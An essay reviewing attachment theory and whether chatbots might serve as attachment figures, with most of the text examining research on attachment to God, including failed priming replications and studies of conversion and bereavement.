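# Do users treat AI assistants as attachment figures, and how should models respond?

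## What is an attachment figure?

Attachment theory describes how people form, rely on and lose close emotional bonds. The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby proposed it in the 1950s to explain a small child's tie to its mother, and later researchers extended it to lovers, friends, therapists, pets and God. Researchers now ask whether it also fits the bonds that some people form with chatbots. Some users go to a chatbot when they are upset, draw confidence from it, and grieve when the company behind it changes it or takes it away. People do all of this with attachment figures, but they also do some of it with cigarettes and television characters, so whether a chatbot qualifies depends on how we define the term.

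Companies sell two kinds of chatbot. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are meant for all sorts of tasks, from fixing code to planning a holiday. Companion apps, such as Replika, offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Users don't always use them as intended, and someone can confide in an assistant for months or ask a companion for a recipe.

### A system that threat switches on

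Infants separated from their parents cry, cling and search for them. Bowlby explained this behaviour by the need for protection, whereas many psychoanalysts of his day traced the child's love back to feeding. Anna Freud called an early stage of that love "cupboard love", as *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* (Ainsworth, 1969) recounts. Drawing on animal research, Bowlby argued that infants who stayed close to a protective adult were more likely to survive and have children of their own. He concluded that natural selection left humans with an "attachment behavioural system", an inborn tendency to seek out a protector when something is wrong.

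The attachment system works something like a thermostat. *Adult Romantic Attachment* (Fraley and Shaver, 2000) describes a child who keeps checking whether the caregiver is nearby and responsive. If so, the child plays and explores. If not, or if something frightening happens, the child tries to bring the caregiver back, with anything from a glance around the room to screaming and clinging, until the child feels safe again. The goal is a feeling of security rather than a particular distance from the caregiver, which is why an adult can sometimes reach it with a phone call or a memory.

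Ordinary things can activate the attachment system. *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023) gives a list taken from Bowlby that includes darkness, illness, tiredness, pain, reminders of death, daily hassles, and the loss of money, status or self-esteem. A sign of disapproval from the attachment figure also activates it. While the system is active, people want comfort from others and have little attention for play, learning or anyone else's troubles.

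Experimental evidence suggests that threat activates the attachment system in adults. Mikulincer and his colleagues flashed threatening words such as "failure" or "illness" very briefly on a screen, then measured how fast people recognised various names. The threatening words sped up recognition of the people whom participants had earlier listed as their sources of safety and care, but not of other people, including family members who weren't on the list. So threat brings a few particular people to mind rather than prompting a general wish for company.

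### What makes a bond an attachment

Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist and Bowlby's main collaborator, defined attachment as a kind of "affectional bond" in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989). She described an affectional bond as a long-lasting tie to someone whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to be close to them, enjoys reunions, is distressed by unexplained separations, and would grieve a permanent loss. In an attachment, the person also looks to the other for security and comfort and, having found them, can go off and do other things. Since some attachments are insecure, Ainsworth required only that the person seek a closeness that would bring security if they found it.

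By Ainsworth's definition, a baby has an attachment to its mother, but the mother has a different kind of bond to the baby. The baby is irreplaceable to her and she would grieve terribly if she lost it, but she doesn't normally look to it for her own safety, so her bond doesn't meet the extra condition. Ainsworth also held that a bond belongs to the individual and not to the pair, so a person can be attached to someone who isn't attached to them.

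Davis and Granqvist (2026), in *Attachment, Religion, and Spirituality*, add that the bond grows through interaction and persists from one situation to the next. They define it as a tie between "perceived living beings", wording that has room for God and leaves the standing of chatbots open. An attachment figure, then, is someone whom a person feels to be irreplaceable, whose closeness the person seeks under threat, and whose loss brings grief. In practice researchers look for four things:

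- closeness: the person tries to stay near the figure, or at least in touch;
- safe haven: the figure gives comfort and protection when the person is in distress;
- secure base: the figure gives the person enough confidence to explore and face challenges independently;
- separation distress: the person suffers when the figure is unavailable or feels distant.

The last is more a sign of the bond than a service the figure provides, and some researchers treat it as part of closeness, which leaves three.

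According to a model by Cindy Hazan and colleagues, which Fraley and Shaver review, young people shifting away from their parents turn to friends and partners first for closeness, then as a safe haven, and last as a secure base. One study Fraley and Shaver cite found that romantic attachments took about two years on average to develop. A relationship can therefore serve as a safe haven for some time before it becomes a full attachment, and some presumably never become one.

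It is hard to measure whether someone has an attachment without also measuring how secure they are in it. If researchers identify attachments by asking people whom they turn to for comfort and encouragement, secure people come out as the most attached. Robert Weiss thought the best marker was prolonged distress after a relationship ends, but people who worry about abandonment might score highest on that measure because they take separations harder. Fraley and Shaver left this problem unsolved in 2000 and asked for indicators that separate having an attachment from being secure or insecure in it. Studies that rely on grief alone call for caution because some of what they measure will be anxiety.

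### When the figure does not respond

The psychologists Mikulincer and Shaver describe the process as a sequence. A person notices a threat and seeks an attachment figure, by going to them, sending a message, or just thinking of them. If the figure responds well, the person's distress falls and they get on with life. The pair's earlier book chapter, *Attachment Processes and Emotion Regulation* (2016), describes the "secure-base script" that people learn when this happens often enough: I hit an obstacle, I ask for help, I feel better, I go back to what I was doing.

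When help doesn't come reliably, people lose faith in asking for it and fall back on two strategies. The first, which psychologists call hyperactivation, is to seek help more intensely by clinging, protesting, watching the other person for signs of withdrawal, and staying upset for longer. The second, called deactivation, is to suppress the need for it by playing down the threat, keeping others at a distance, and coping alone.

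How a child adapts to poor care seems to depend on whether the caregiver is inconsistent or rejecting. Ainsworth's team watched mothers and infants at home and then in a laboratory procedure called the Strange Situation, in which a parent leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and comes back. About 60% of children protest, accept comfort when the parent returns and go back to playing, according to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*. Roughly 20% become extremely distressed and are hard to soothe, and their mothers tended to respond inconsistently at home. Another 20% or so show little distress and avoid the returning parent, and their mothers tended to rebuff attempts at closeness. Both strategies make sense given the care these children received. Crying harder may get more care from a parent who responds only some of the time, while a child who is usually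 rejected does better not to ask.

In adults, the two strategies show up as two dimensions, which researchers measure by questionnaire. People high in attachment anxiety persistently worry about rejection or abandonment and seek reassurance intensely. People high in attachment avoidance are persistently uncomfortable with closeness and with relying on others. Everyone falls somewhere on both dimensions, and people who score low on both count as secure.

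People high in avoidance can still need others. The University of Illinois overview describes an experiment in which Fraley and Shaver had adults talk about losing their partner. Those high in avoidance and low in anxiety were as physiologically aroused as everyone else, as measured by skin conductance. But they were better at suppressing their thoughts and feelings when the researchers told them to.

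Anxious and avoidant attachment also depart from the secure-base script at different points. *Attachment Processes and Emotion Regulation* reports a study in which Mikulincer and colleagues showed young adults pictures of a troubled person and asked them to write a story. Anxious participants more often had the character seek support but get no relief from it. Avoidant participants more often had the character recover without any support.

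### What people carry into new relationships

Bowlby called the learned expectations behind attachment "internal working models". A person holds a model of others (will they come if I call?) and a model of the self (am I worth coming for?), and both guide new relationships. These models tend to persist because people use them to interpret a new partner's behaviour. But they do change, particularly when new experience contradicts them sharply and for a long time.

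A person's attachment patterns also differ far more from one relationship to another than popular talk of "attachment styles" suggests. Many people are at ease with a best friend but anxious with their mother. *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences…* (Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that correlations between an adult's patterns in different relationships average only about .20, which means that two relationships share about 4% of their variation. The University of Illinois overview gives a higher range for parents and romantic partners, roughly .20 to .50, but even a correlation of .50 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

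Attachment anxiety seems to be more consistent across a person's relationships than avoidance, which depends more on the particular relationship. *Adult attachment style across individuals and role-relationships* found this by having college students rate five relationships each, on two or three occasions some weeks apart. The proposed explanation is that anxiety reflects how people see themselves, a view they bring to every relationship, whereas avoidance reflects how they see the other person.

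Childhood relationships predict adult attachment only weakly. Dugan and colleagues used data on 705 people from infancy to about age 29, and found that the early quality of the relationship with the mother typically accounted for around 3% of the differences in adult anxiety and avoidance. Childhood friendships accounted for 10% to 11% of the differences in avoidance towards adult friends and partners. So how someone relates to their parents, or to people in general, only roughly predicts how they will relate to a new attachment figure.

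### How people respond to loss

Separation from an attachment figure typically leads to protest, then despair, then reorganisation (which Bowlby called detachment). According to Davis and Granqvist, each phase has a function. Protest, which includes crying, anger and searching, may bring the figure back. Despair reduces the distress when protest has failed. During reorganisation, the person learns to manage without the figure and becomes able to form new bonds.

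Adults go through something similar after a death or a break-up. Bereaved people may yearn for years, and may mistake a passer-by for the person who died. People can also reorganise without letting go. Fraley and Shaver point to research in which widowed people and bereaved children continued the bond, keeping a special place for the dead among the people who mattered to them.

### What attachment is not

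An attachment figure is more than someone we like or have frequent contact with. People like plenty of colleagues whom they would never call from a hospital and would miss only mildly, for a week or so, if they moved to another firm. Most of us also use email frequently without being attached to it.

One-sided ties to media figures, which psychologists call parasocial relationships, are harder to classify. A viewer may feel that she knows a presenter who has no idea she exists. The one-sidedness doesn't rule out attachment, because Ainsworth located the bond in the individual. But these ties usually lack the other features of attachment. The presenter can't respond when the viewer is frightened, and most viewers don't seek out the presenter at such moments. A chatbot does respond, so the comparison with television only partly applies.

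Dependence is the easiest of these to confuse with attachment, and Ainsworth spent much of her 1969 paper distinguishing the two. Attachment is to a specific individual, whereas a dependent person needs help, attention or approval and it makes little difference who provides it. An attachment also survives distance and long separations, while dependence varies with the situation. Dependence implies helplessness, but attachment doesn't have to, since children form their strongest bonds in the same years that they become more capable. Mikulincer and Shaver likewise stress that the purpose of the attachment system isn't perpetual clinging, as good comfort leaves a person freer to act alone.

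Addiction involves craving, loss of control, and continuing despite harm. It can look like attachment because both cause distress when the thing or person is out of reach. But an attachment figure, such as a spouse, is much harder to replace than an addictive product. A smoker who runs out will generally take another brand. Relief in a secure attachment also helps people return to the rest of their lives, while addiction tends to crowd the rest out. This second difference is a weaker test than it seems, because anxious attachment can crowd things out too. A person can also have an attachment and a compulsive habit at the same time.

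### A bad day at work

Take an accountant whose manager pulls her report apart in front of the whole team. On the train home she opens a chatbot.

If a user opens a chatbot because she is hurt, tells it what happened and calms down, the chatbot has served as a safe haven on that occasion. The case for calling it an attachment figure is stronger if she does this mainly on bad days and wouldn't accept a substitute for that particular chatbot.

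Suppose she then decides to ask the manager for a proper meeting, and walks in the next morning less afraid than she would have been without the chatbot. The chatbot has acted as a secure base, because it gave her more courage to do something away from the screen. If it had only drafted the email for her, it would have helped with a task, as a template might have.

Or perhaps she opens it out of habit, on that train every evening no matter how her day went, and reads the news instead when it is down.

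Insecure patterns make attachment harder to recognize. An accountant high in attachment anxiety might ask whether it was her fault, feel better for a minute, and ask again, without ever putting the phone away. One high in avoidance might ask for help with a spreadsheet and not mention the meeting. To the chatbot, the avoidant accountant's conversation would look just like the habitual user's.

One evening also couldn't show that she is attached to the chatbot, even if it went perfectly. She might have been just as happy to confide in a stranger. It would take months to see whether the chatbot is irreplaceable to her, and it would be clearest if she lost access to it.

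## Can a God who is never seen be an attachment figure?

For more than three decades, psychologists of religion have studied whether people can be attached to God, who has no body. Many believers talk to God daily and turn to God when they are frightened, though researchers can observe only the believer's side of the exchange. In the early 1990s, Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver proposed that this relationship is an attachment in Bowlby's sense. Pehr Granqvist of Stockholm University has since led much of the research. Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver concluded in *Religion as Attachment* (2010) that believers' perceived relationships with God "meet the definitional criteria" for attachment. This claim is about the believer's mind, so it can be true whether or not God exists.

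### How the bond matches the definition

Davis and Granqvist go through the features of attachment and find each of them in the lives of believers. For irreplaceability, they point to the teaching of Judaism, Christianity and Islam that there is one God, who knows everything, can do anything and is always present. Bowlby thought that children see their attachment figures as stronger and wiser than themselves, and God fits that description better than any parent. But this is mostly evidence about doctrine, and someone can accept that God is unique without feeling that they need God.

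Believers pray, worship and perform rituals to feel close to God, even though they believe God is everywhere. In *Attachment Theory and Religion*, Cherniak, Mikulincer and colleagues (2021) interpret many prayers as requests for a safe haven. They interpret gestures such as raising the arms the same way, which toddlers also do when they want to be picked up.

There is a lot of evidence that people go to God for comfort. Davis and Granqvist cite longitudinal studies of people who lived through natural disasters, terrorist attacks and bereavement. They also cite a study by Tamminen, which found that 40% of school-aged children in Finland, a highly secular country, said they felt especially close to God when they were lonely or in danger.

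There is less evidence that God serves as a secure base. Cherniak and colleagues point to a study by Beck, in which people with a secure attachment to God explored theological questions more and were more tolerant of other views, while holding firmly to their own beliefs. This resembles a child who explores further because a parent is near.

As for separation, God can't die or move away but can feel absent. Believers who are used to God's comfort may become distressed or angry when they stop feeling it, an experience Christian mystics call the "dark night of the soul". Researchers know little about how it unfolds, and Cherniak and colleagues list separation from God and loss of God among the field's unanswered questions.

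### Priming experiments

Believers know what they are supposed to say about God, so their answers to a questionnaire may reflect their religion's teaching more than any bond with God. Researchers have tried to get around this with priming, in which they show people a word or image, often too briefly to notice, and measure whether it changes what they think of or do next.

Birgegard and Granqvist ran three such experiments in 2004, with 29, 47 and 89 participants. Two used a hidden message about separation from God, and the other used one about separation from the participant's mother. If God is an attachment figure, a hint of separation should make people seek God. The results only suggested that people did so more overall. It was clearer that people who remembered secure relationships with their parents turned towards God more after the message and people who remembered insecure ones did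 so less, though the samples were small for a comparison by childhood history. Cherniak and colleagues nonetheless say the adults in these experiments reacted with increased closeness to God, which is a stronger claim than the original results support.

*Experimental Findings on God as an Attachment Figure* (Granqvist, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2012) reports four studies of Israeli Jews, three of which used subliminal primes. The method came from Mikulincer's earlier work showing that threat brings attachment figures to mind. In one of these three studies, participants decided whether strings of letters were real words, and a threatening prime such as "failure" made them quicker to recognise words related to God. In another, the prime "God" made them quicker to recognise positive words associated with a secure base. In the last of the three, a religious symbol made them like neutral material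 more. The word-recognition effects were weaker in people high in attachment avoidance.

These results were mostly independent of how religious the participants were, which is a problem for the theory. If the experiments detected a personal bond with God, devout people should have shown it most strongly. Someone who grew up in Israel might link God with protection without having any relationship with God, much as most adults link Father Christmas with presents. Recognising a confident word quickly is also very different from acting confidently.

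### Does a reminder of God make people bolder?

*Anticipating Divine Protection?* (Kupor, Laurin and Levav, 2015) is the main test of God as a secure base. It reports eight experiments, mostly with paid online participants. In the first, 61 people rearranged jumbled words into sentences, and half of them were given some sentences with words such as "divine". Everyone then rated how likely they were to do 40 risky things. The group reminded of God averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale, and the others averaged 2.32. In the second, 202 people named a recreational risk they had been considering, and those reminded of God rated themselves more likely to take it within a month (3.38 against 2.77 out of 7).

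Other experiments measured behaviour. The researchers offered participants an extra 25 cents to look at bright colours and falsely warned them that the colours might damage their eyes. Of those who had read a paragraph about God, 95.5% took the offer, compared with 84.3% of the rest. The researchers also placed advertisements on a social network. Adding "God knows what you're missing!" increased clicks on one for skydiving but reduced clicks on one that offered to teach bribery.

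Kupor and colleagues thought people took more risks because they expected God to protect them. Participants reminded of God judged risky activities less dangerous. In an experiment with 98 people, thinking about God's protection made only those who felt securely attached to God more willing to take a risk. In the last experiment, people played for money by pumping up a virtual balloon that the researchers had rigged to burst. Those reminded of God beforehand then felt worse about God than the others did, as if God had let them down. Reminding people of dentists did not make them feel worse about their dentist.

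The case is weaker than these results suggest because the first two experiments failed to replicate. Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated them with 1,104 people, about four times the original number, after two of the original authors had advised on the design. Kupor and colleagues had reported effects of 0.57 and 0.32 standard deviations. Gervais and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 in the first experiment and 0.11 in the opposite direction in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. When they pooled the old and new data, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of about eleven. Believers didn't respond any differently from non-believers. Participants made a well-known reasoning error at the expected rates, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the failure. FORRT's replication record for *Anticipating Divine Protection?* lists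 one further attempt, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, which also failed.

Some of the original researchers also failed to replicate the findings. Gruneau Brulin, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Religion vs. the Welfare State*, repeated both the threat experiment and a risk-taking experiment in Sweden and the United States. The team included Granqvist and Mikulincer, who had run the Israeli studies, and Laurin, who had co-written the risk-taking paper. Threat didn't bring God to mind in either country. Reminders of religion didn't generally make people take more risks, and they made the Swedes more cautious.

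That team's failure to replicate the effect is more surprising because the team included an original author. Priming research as a whole has a poor record, and *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, a review of 70 close replications, found that only 17% gave a significant result in the original direction. But teams that included an original author succeeded 12 times out of 18, which accounts for practically all of the successes.

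Gruneau Brulin and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the failures, and Israelis may well respond to threat differently from Swedes. But culture doesn't explain much about the failure on risk-taking, because Gervais and colleagues recruited Americans through the same website as the original study. The theory gets better support from the highly religious participants in the 2018 study, who did take more risks after a reminder of religion. The theory predicts this, since a reminder should embolden only people who already have the bond. Still, this was one subgroup in a study that mostly found no effect, and someone should test it again with devout participants only.

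Davis and Granqvist (2026) still give the 2015 experiments as their first evidence that God serves as a secure base. They don't mention the failed replications in that passage, including the one Granqvist co-wrote.

Even if the experiments had replicated, they might not have measured the effect of a secure base. One of the risks was riding a motorcycle without a helmet. A toddler with a secure base explores the room because help is nearby if she needs it, not because she thinks the stairs are less steep. Feeling protected from harm is closer to the safe haven, and it could make someone reckless without making them more capable.

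### Patients facing serious illness

A serious illness is a better example of a challenge that calls for a secure base. Cassibba, Papagna and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Attachment to God…*, studied 105 people with cancer or on dialysis. Patients securely attached to God showed more "fighting spirit", and insecurely attached patients showed more hopelessness, even after accounting for religious coping. Another Italian study of cancer patients, *L'attaccamento al partner e a Dio*, by Cassibba, Costantino and colleagues, also linked insecure attachment to God with less fighting spirit and more anxiety. Patients securely attached to God felt less stress, but secure attachment to a partner was not linked to lower stress.

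This doesn't show that God gave the patients courage, because people who are hopeful by temperament might find it easier to trust God. There is some evidence that mood can affect how people relate to God. Cherniak and colleagues cite a study of Belgian nursing home residents in which depressive feelings predicted a later increase in insecure attachment to God.

### Can someone be attached to a figure who never answers?

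By Davis and Granqvist's definition, an attachment grows through interaction. A mother who hears her child cry comes into the room, but God does nothing that an observer could record.

Their reply draws on child development. Babies under about 18 months generally can't become attached to a figure without a body, because they depend on the caregiver's physical presence. But they are learning that people still exist when out of sight, and by the end of the second year they can hold an absent person in mind. Between about three and six, children come to understand that other people have their own thoughts and intentions. A girl whose mother has gone out can now comfort herself with the thought that her mother means to come back. She is relying on her mother's mind while her mother's body is elsewhere, and it is not a large step from that to relying on a mind that has no body.

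School-aged children picture God as less human than preschoolers do but report feeling closer to God, so God doesn't seem to be just an imaginary parent.

I think this answers part of the objection, because it removes the reason for excluding God by definition. Adults also draw comfort from the thought of a person who isn't there. But the girl is confident in her mother because her mother has come back many times, whereas believers learn what God is like from their families, from scripture and from how they interpret events. Defenders can add that prayer doesn't feel one-sided to the person praying. Cherniak and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which highly religious people used areas involved in social thinking when they prayed in their own words. That is good evidence that they were addressing someone, but it doesn't show attachment, since people also address strangers.

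### Questionnaires, other religions and other uses of religion

Most of the remaining evidence comes from questionnaires, often filled in once by small groups of volunteers. Cherniak and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the questions can overlap in meaning. For example, one scale of attachment to God includes the item "God knows when I need support". If people who agree with that also say they feel supported, the researcher may have asked the same thing twice. The priming experiments were supposed to provide a different kind of evidence, but they failed, so the case depends more on self-report than its supporters had hoped.

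The research also comes mainly from Christians, Jews and Muslims, whose religions encourage a personal relationship with God. Davis and Granqvist reply that people in other traditions form such relationships too, including many Hindus and even followers of religions that officially teach an impersonal force. Kumari and Pirta (2009), in *Exploring Human Relationship with God as a Secure Base*, report three studies from India. Their interviews gave some support to the idea of God as a secure base, but scores on the usual dimensions of anxiety and avoidance weren't normally distributed, so the Western measures may not work as well there. Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver had already conceded that a narrow attachment model leaves out much of Buddhism and New Age spirituality. So a relationship with God can be an attachment, but for many religious people it may not be.

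Religion also gives people moral rules, a community and a sense of meaning, so a widow who feels better after church may have been helped by her friends there. Researchers can partly account for these other influences by measuring them. Cherniak and colleagues cite studies in which secure attachment to God predicted better mental health even after accounting for social support, religious commitment and attachment to other people. Attachment to God therefore seems to have its own link to mental health, although these studies don't show that it causes the improvement.

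### What counts as enough evidence

In *God and Place as Attachment "Figures"* (2019), Joel Gruneau Brulin of Stockholm University argues that a definition of attachment figures based only on function is too broad, because many things make people feel safe. A welfare state would qualify under that definition. It looks after people when they are ill or old, and people in countries with generous welfare systems tend to be less religious. Gruneau Brulin also rejects a strict list of essential features, because it would ignore how attachment changes as children's minds mature.

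He prefers to ask how closely a relationship resembles the clearest cases, such as a child's bond with a parent. The idea comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that members of a category can resemble one another, as relatives do, without all having any one feature in common. In his 2021 thesis, Gruneau Brulin adds that the figure must allow a personal relationship. By this standard, God qualifies but the welfare state doesn't, and he doubts that a beloved place does.

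Resemblance to attachment comes in degrees, so it matters which features researchers have demonstrated. Frequent prayer shows that someone seeks closeness, and feeling calmer afterwards shows that they find comfort. Neither shows that they face difficulties with more confidence, as people with a secure base do. The evidence that God is a secure base consists mainly of correlations and some experiments that didn't replicate. A claim that a chatbot is one would need its own evidence. A convincing study would follow people over time and compare what those with and without the bond do when they face a real challenge on their own.

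## Which believers turn to God for security, and why?

Some believers take every trouble to God, while others with the same creed rarely ask God for anything. Psychologists have offered two explanations that seem to contradict each other. People who can rely on others may find it easy to rely on God as well, or people who can't rely on others may need God more. Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver proposed both, as rival explanations, in the early 1990s, and psychologists of religion have been trying to work out ever since how both could be right.

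### Two papers from one survey

According to the correspondence hypothesis, people's attachment patterns with other people carry over to God. This builds on Bowlby's idea of internal working models. A child who learns that others come when she calls would grow up expecting the same of God, while a child who learns that others are cold or erratic would expect God to be like that too. Under the compensation hypothesis, people turn to God as a substitute because human attachment figures seem unavailable or inadequate. Kirkpatrick and Shaver took this idea from Ainsworth, who thought people could find surrogates for caregivers who had let them down.

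According to Davis and Granqvist, Kirkpatrick and Shaver then found support for both hypotheses in one survey of American adults. In a 1990 paper, Kirkpatrick and Shaver grouped respondents by how they remembered their mothers. Those who recalled an avoidant relationship, in which they had kept their distance from her, were the most religious. They also believed most strongly in a personal God with whom they had a relationship, and saw God as especially loving, which looks like compensation. In a 1992 paper, the researchers grouped the same people by how they related to romantic partners. The secure ones were the most committed to their religion and had the most positive image of God, as the correspondence hypothesis predicts.

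Both results can be true because the two papers measured different relationships. Someone with a distant mother and a happy marriage would count as insecure in the 1990 paper and secure in the 1992 one. Many people fit that description, since patterns with parents and with partners are only loosely related. But the 1990 result fits compensation less well than it first appears. People who remembered an anxious relationship with their mother were not especially religious, although they should have wanted a substitute at least as much as people with distant mothers. The result also held only among people whose mothers weren't very religious, a restriction that turned out to be important.

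### A theory that could not lose

The problem with the two hypotheses was that together they could explain almost anything. Correspondence would account for secure people being closer to God, and compensation would account for insecure people being closer. The compensation hypothesis also didn't specify what the substitute bond would be like, so an insecure person could fit it by either clinging anxiously to God or trusting God completely. Davis and Granqvist concede that virtually any finding other than no link at all would have confirmed the theory.

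Some studies found no link. *Attachment Styles and the Intensity of Religious Attitude in Secondary School Students* (2003) reports questionnaire results from two groups of Polish pupils, one of 142 and one of 281. Among the girls, religiousness was not significantly related to either childhood or current attachment. The boys' answers mostly supported the correspondence hypothesis. Neither hypothesis explains why girls and boys differ.

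In 1999 Granqvist and his colleague Berit Hagekull proposed a fix, which they called socialised correspondence. They added the parents' religiousness as a moderator, meaning a variable that changes how two others are related. Children learn most readily from parents they trust, so children who are secure with their parents should take up religion if their parents are devout and atheism if their parents are atheists.

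Combined with compensation, this gives four predictions.

| | Religious parents | Non-religious parents |
|---|---|---|
| Secure with parents | Usually adopts their religion and trusts God | Usually stays non-religious, with no bond to God |
| Insecure with parents | Less likely to keep their religion, and may abandon it | More likely to turn to God, often suddenly and under stress |

This version is a great improvement because it can be tested. It would be undermined if secure children of atheists became religious more often than insecure ones, or if insecure children of devout parents followed their parents' religion more closely than secure ones. It also suggests another explanation for the 1990 paper's findings. When mothers weren't religious, their secure children presumably weren't either, and that alone would make the avoidant group look devout by comparison. Some of the apparent compensation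 may therefore reflect secure people adopting their mothers' indifference to religion.

The evidence for socialised correspondence is fairly good. Cherniak and colleagues report that among people with very religious parents, those who remember responsive care are more religious than those who don't. They also cite a short-term study of adolescents in which those who were secure with their parents were more likely to reaffirm their parents' faith later. Davis and Granqvist cite a 2024 study by Zarzycka and others suggesting that insecure people from highly religious homes may be more likely to leave the religion.

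But it's less clear that attachment explains all this. Children might copy parents they get on with for ordinary reasons, such as spending more time with them and arguing less. Genes may also contribute, since Davis and Granqvist put the genetic share of differences in adolescent and adult attachment at 36% to 45%. Their example, Anne Frank, fits either explanation. She was very close to her liberal father, and her religion came to resemble his more than her observant mother's.

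### Three processes instead of two rivals

Davis and Granqvist no longer treat the hypotheses as competitors. They describe three processes, any of which may operate in the same person. In the first, people carry over their working models of other people to God, whether those models are positive or negative. The second is socialised correspondence, which they extend beyond parents to friends, partners, teachers, congregations and the wider culture. The third is compensation, which they divide into two forms. Dispositional compensation is a lasting habit of turning to God, typically in people whose human relationships have been insecure. Situational compensation is turning to God in a crisis, which anyone might do, however secure they normally are.

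Both forms of compensation start when someone in distress looks for comfort and finds nobody suitable, or finds that the people available don't help. The person may then turn to God. If God seems absent too, the distress gets worse, and the person clings or withdraws. Who turns to God is therefore a separate question from how the relationship goes. An anxious woman might turn to God because her husband is unreliable, which is compensation, and then worry that God has given up on her, which is correspondence.

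The evidence that working models carry over to God comes mostly from questionnaires. Among American students, Turkish Muslims and Polish Catholics, people who are insecure with parents or partners tend to be insecure with God as well. But a gloomy person might rate her parents, her partner and God all badly because of her mood. Some studies avoid this problem. Cherniak and colleagues cite one by Cassibba and others that assessed mothers through the Adult Attachment Interview, in which trained coders judge how coherently someone talks about childhood. The mothers' children then showed how close they felt God to be. Children of secure mothers felt God was closer, and one person's mood could not explain this result because the two measures came from different people. Cherniak and colleagues also describe an unpublished study in which coders' estimates of how sensitive people's parents had been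 predicted how benevolent those people's picture of God was three years later.

We shouldn't expect people's attachment patterns to carry over strongly to God, since even their human relationships resemble one another only weakly. It would be odd if a woman's attachment to God resembled her attachment to her mother much more closely than her attachment to her husband does.

Combining the processes, though, brings back some of the old problem. Davis and Granqvist now apply compensation to people with or without an insecure history, and with or without a religious upbringing, which covers everyone. Their account of Abraham Lincoln shows how flexible the scheme has become. Lincoln had a violent, distant father and lost his devout mother at nine. As a young man he was so hostile to Christianity that he became known as an "infidel", and they attribute this hostility to insecurity carrying over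 to God. After his small son Edward died in 1850, he gradually returned to faith, which they attribute to compensation. They classify it as dispositional compensation, although it followed a bereavement and wasn't sudden. Each explanation is plausible, but they could also have used the scheme to explain Lincoln staying an atheist or being devout all along.

Researchers can test the scheme only if they first predict which process will dominate, in whom and when. They have made such predictions for sudden conversion and, to some extent, for loss.

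### Sudden conversion

Psychologists have long disagreed about what a typical religious conversion looks like. In the classic account, which goes back to William James in 1902, conversion happens suddenly, at a time of distress, and transforms the convert. Later researchers described a more gradual process. Granqvist (2003), in *Attachment Theory and Religious Conversions*, argued that both kinds happen, but to different people. Insecure people would be expected to convert suddenly because they are looking for relief, while secure people would gradually adopt the religion of those around them.

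*Religious conversion and perceived childhood attachment* (Granqvist and Kirkpatrick, 2004) combined 11 questionnaire studies from several countries, with 1,465 participants. Sudden conversion was associated with memories of insecure relationships with parents, while gradual religious change and conversion that wasn't sudden were associated with memories of secure ones. The effects were "small to medium".

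By the usual convention, that means a gap between groups of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen sudden convert would report a less secure childhood than a randomly chosen other person about 56 to 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no link. About half of all adults are insecure and sudden conversions are much rarer, so most insecure people never have one. The theory describes a real tendency, but it would be a poor way to predict who will convert.

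A more serious weakness is that these studies asked adults to remember their childhoods. Many churches encourage converts to tell a story in which life was bleak until they found God, and someone who tells that story often may come to remember her childhood as bleaker than it was. A convert may also have quarrelled with her parents about her new religion and think worse of them for it. Either would produce the same correlation, with the conversion causing the memory.

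Studies using other methods have produced similar results. *Attachment Predicts Adolescent Conversions at Young Life Religious Summer Camps* describes a study at camps run by an American Christian youth organisation. Instead of relying on a tick-box question about conversion, the researchers analysed the stories that 162 adolescents told about their faith. The type of conversion in the stories was related to attachment to parents, in line with both hypotheses. Cherniak and colleagues also point to longitudinal studies and to one that used the Adult Attachment Interview. The interview is still about childhood, but coders look at how people talk about the past, so it depends less on the accuracy of their memories. Biased memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

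I'm less convinced that the pattern shows people using God as a substitute. In *Apostasy and Conversion*, Greenwald, Mikulincer and colleagues questioned 280 Israeli Jews who had either converted or left religion. People high in attachment anxiety reported more sudden changes and a stronger rejection of their parents' level of religiosity. But attachment had much the same associations in both groups, and people who give up God can hardly be using God as a substitute parent. Perhaps insecure people are less settled in their beliefs, and sometimes end up religious as a result. Cherniak and colleagues describe the finding as "religious instability", and they note that support for compensation seems mainly limited to conversion and its motives. A defender of compensation could answer that leaving a religion also brings comfort, such as new friends or freedom from a frightening God, but then compensation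 would no longer be specifically about God.

### After a breakup or a death

If people turn to God because they lack a human attachment figure, they should do so most when they have just lost one. Granqvist and Hagekull (2003) tested this by examining whether attachment and relationship status together predicted religious change over time in adolescents. Insecure adolescents were especially likely to become more religious after a romantic breakup. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows change in the same people and links it to a particular loss.

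The size of the effect is harder to judge because Davis and Granqvist cite the study without giving figures. They also cite it as evidence for both dispositional and situational compensation. This is somewhat justified, since the adolescents had both an insecure history and a recent loss. But studying only insecure people in a crisis can't show how much the insecurity and the crisis each contributed. For that, researchers would have to compare secure and insecure people who had suffered the same loss.

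Brown, Nesse and colleagues came close to doing so in *Religion and emotional compensation* (2004). They used a survey of older couples that had asked people about their religion before a spouse died, so nobody had to recall while grieving how religious they had been. They followed 103 widowed people at 6, 24 and 48 months after the death. The survey also included matched people who hadn't lost a spouse, which helps separate the effects of bereavement from those of aging.

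Widowed people came to attach more importance to their religious beliefs, and those who did so grieved less. According to Davis and Granqvist, both secure and insecure people showed this increase, as situational compensation predicts. Insecure people benefited most from it, which fits the idea of God as a substitute attachment figure, because people who can lean on others have less need of one.

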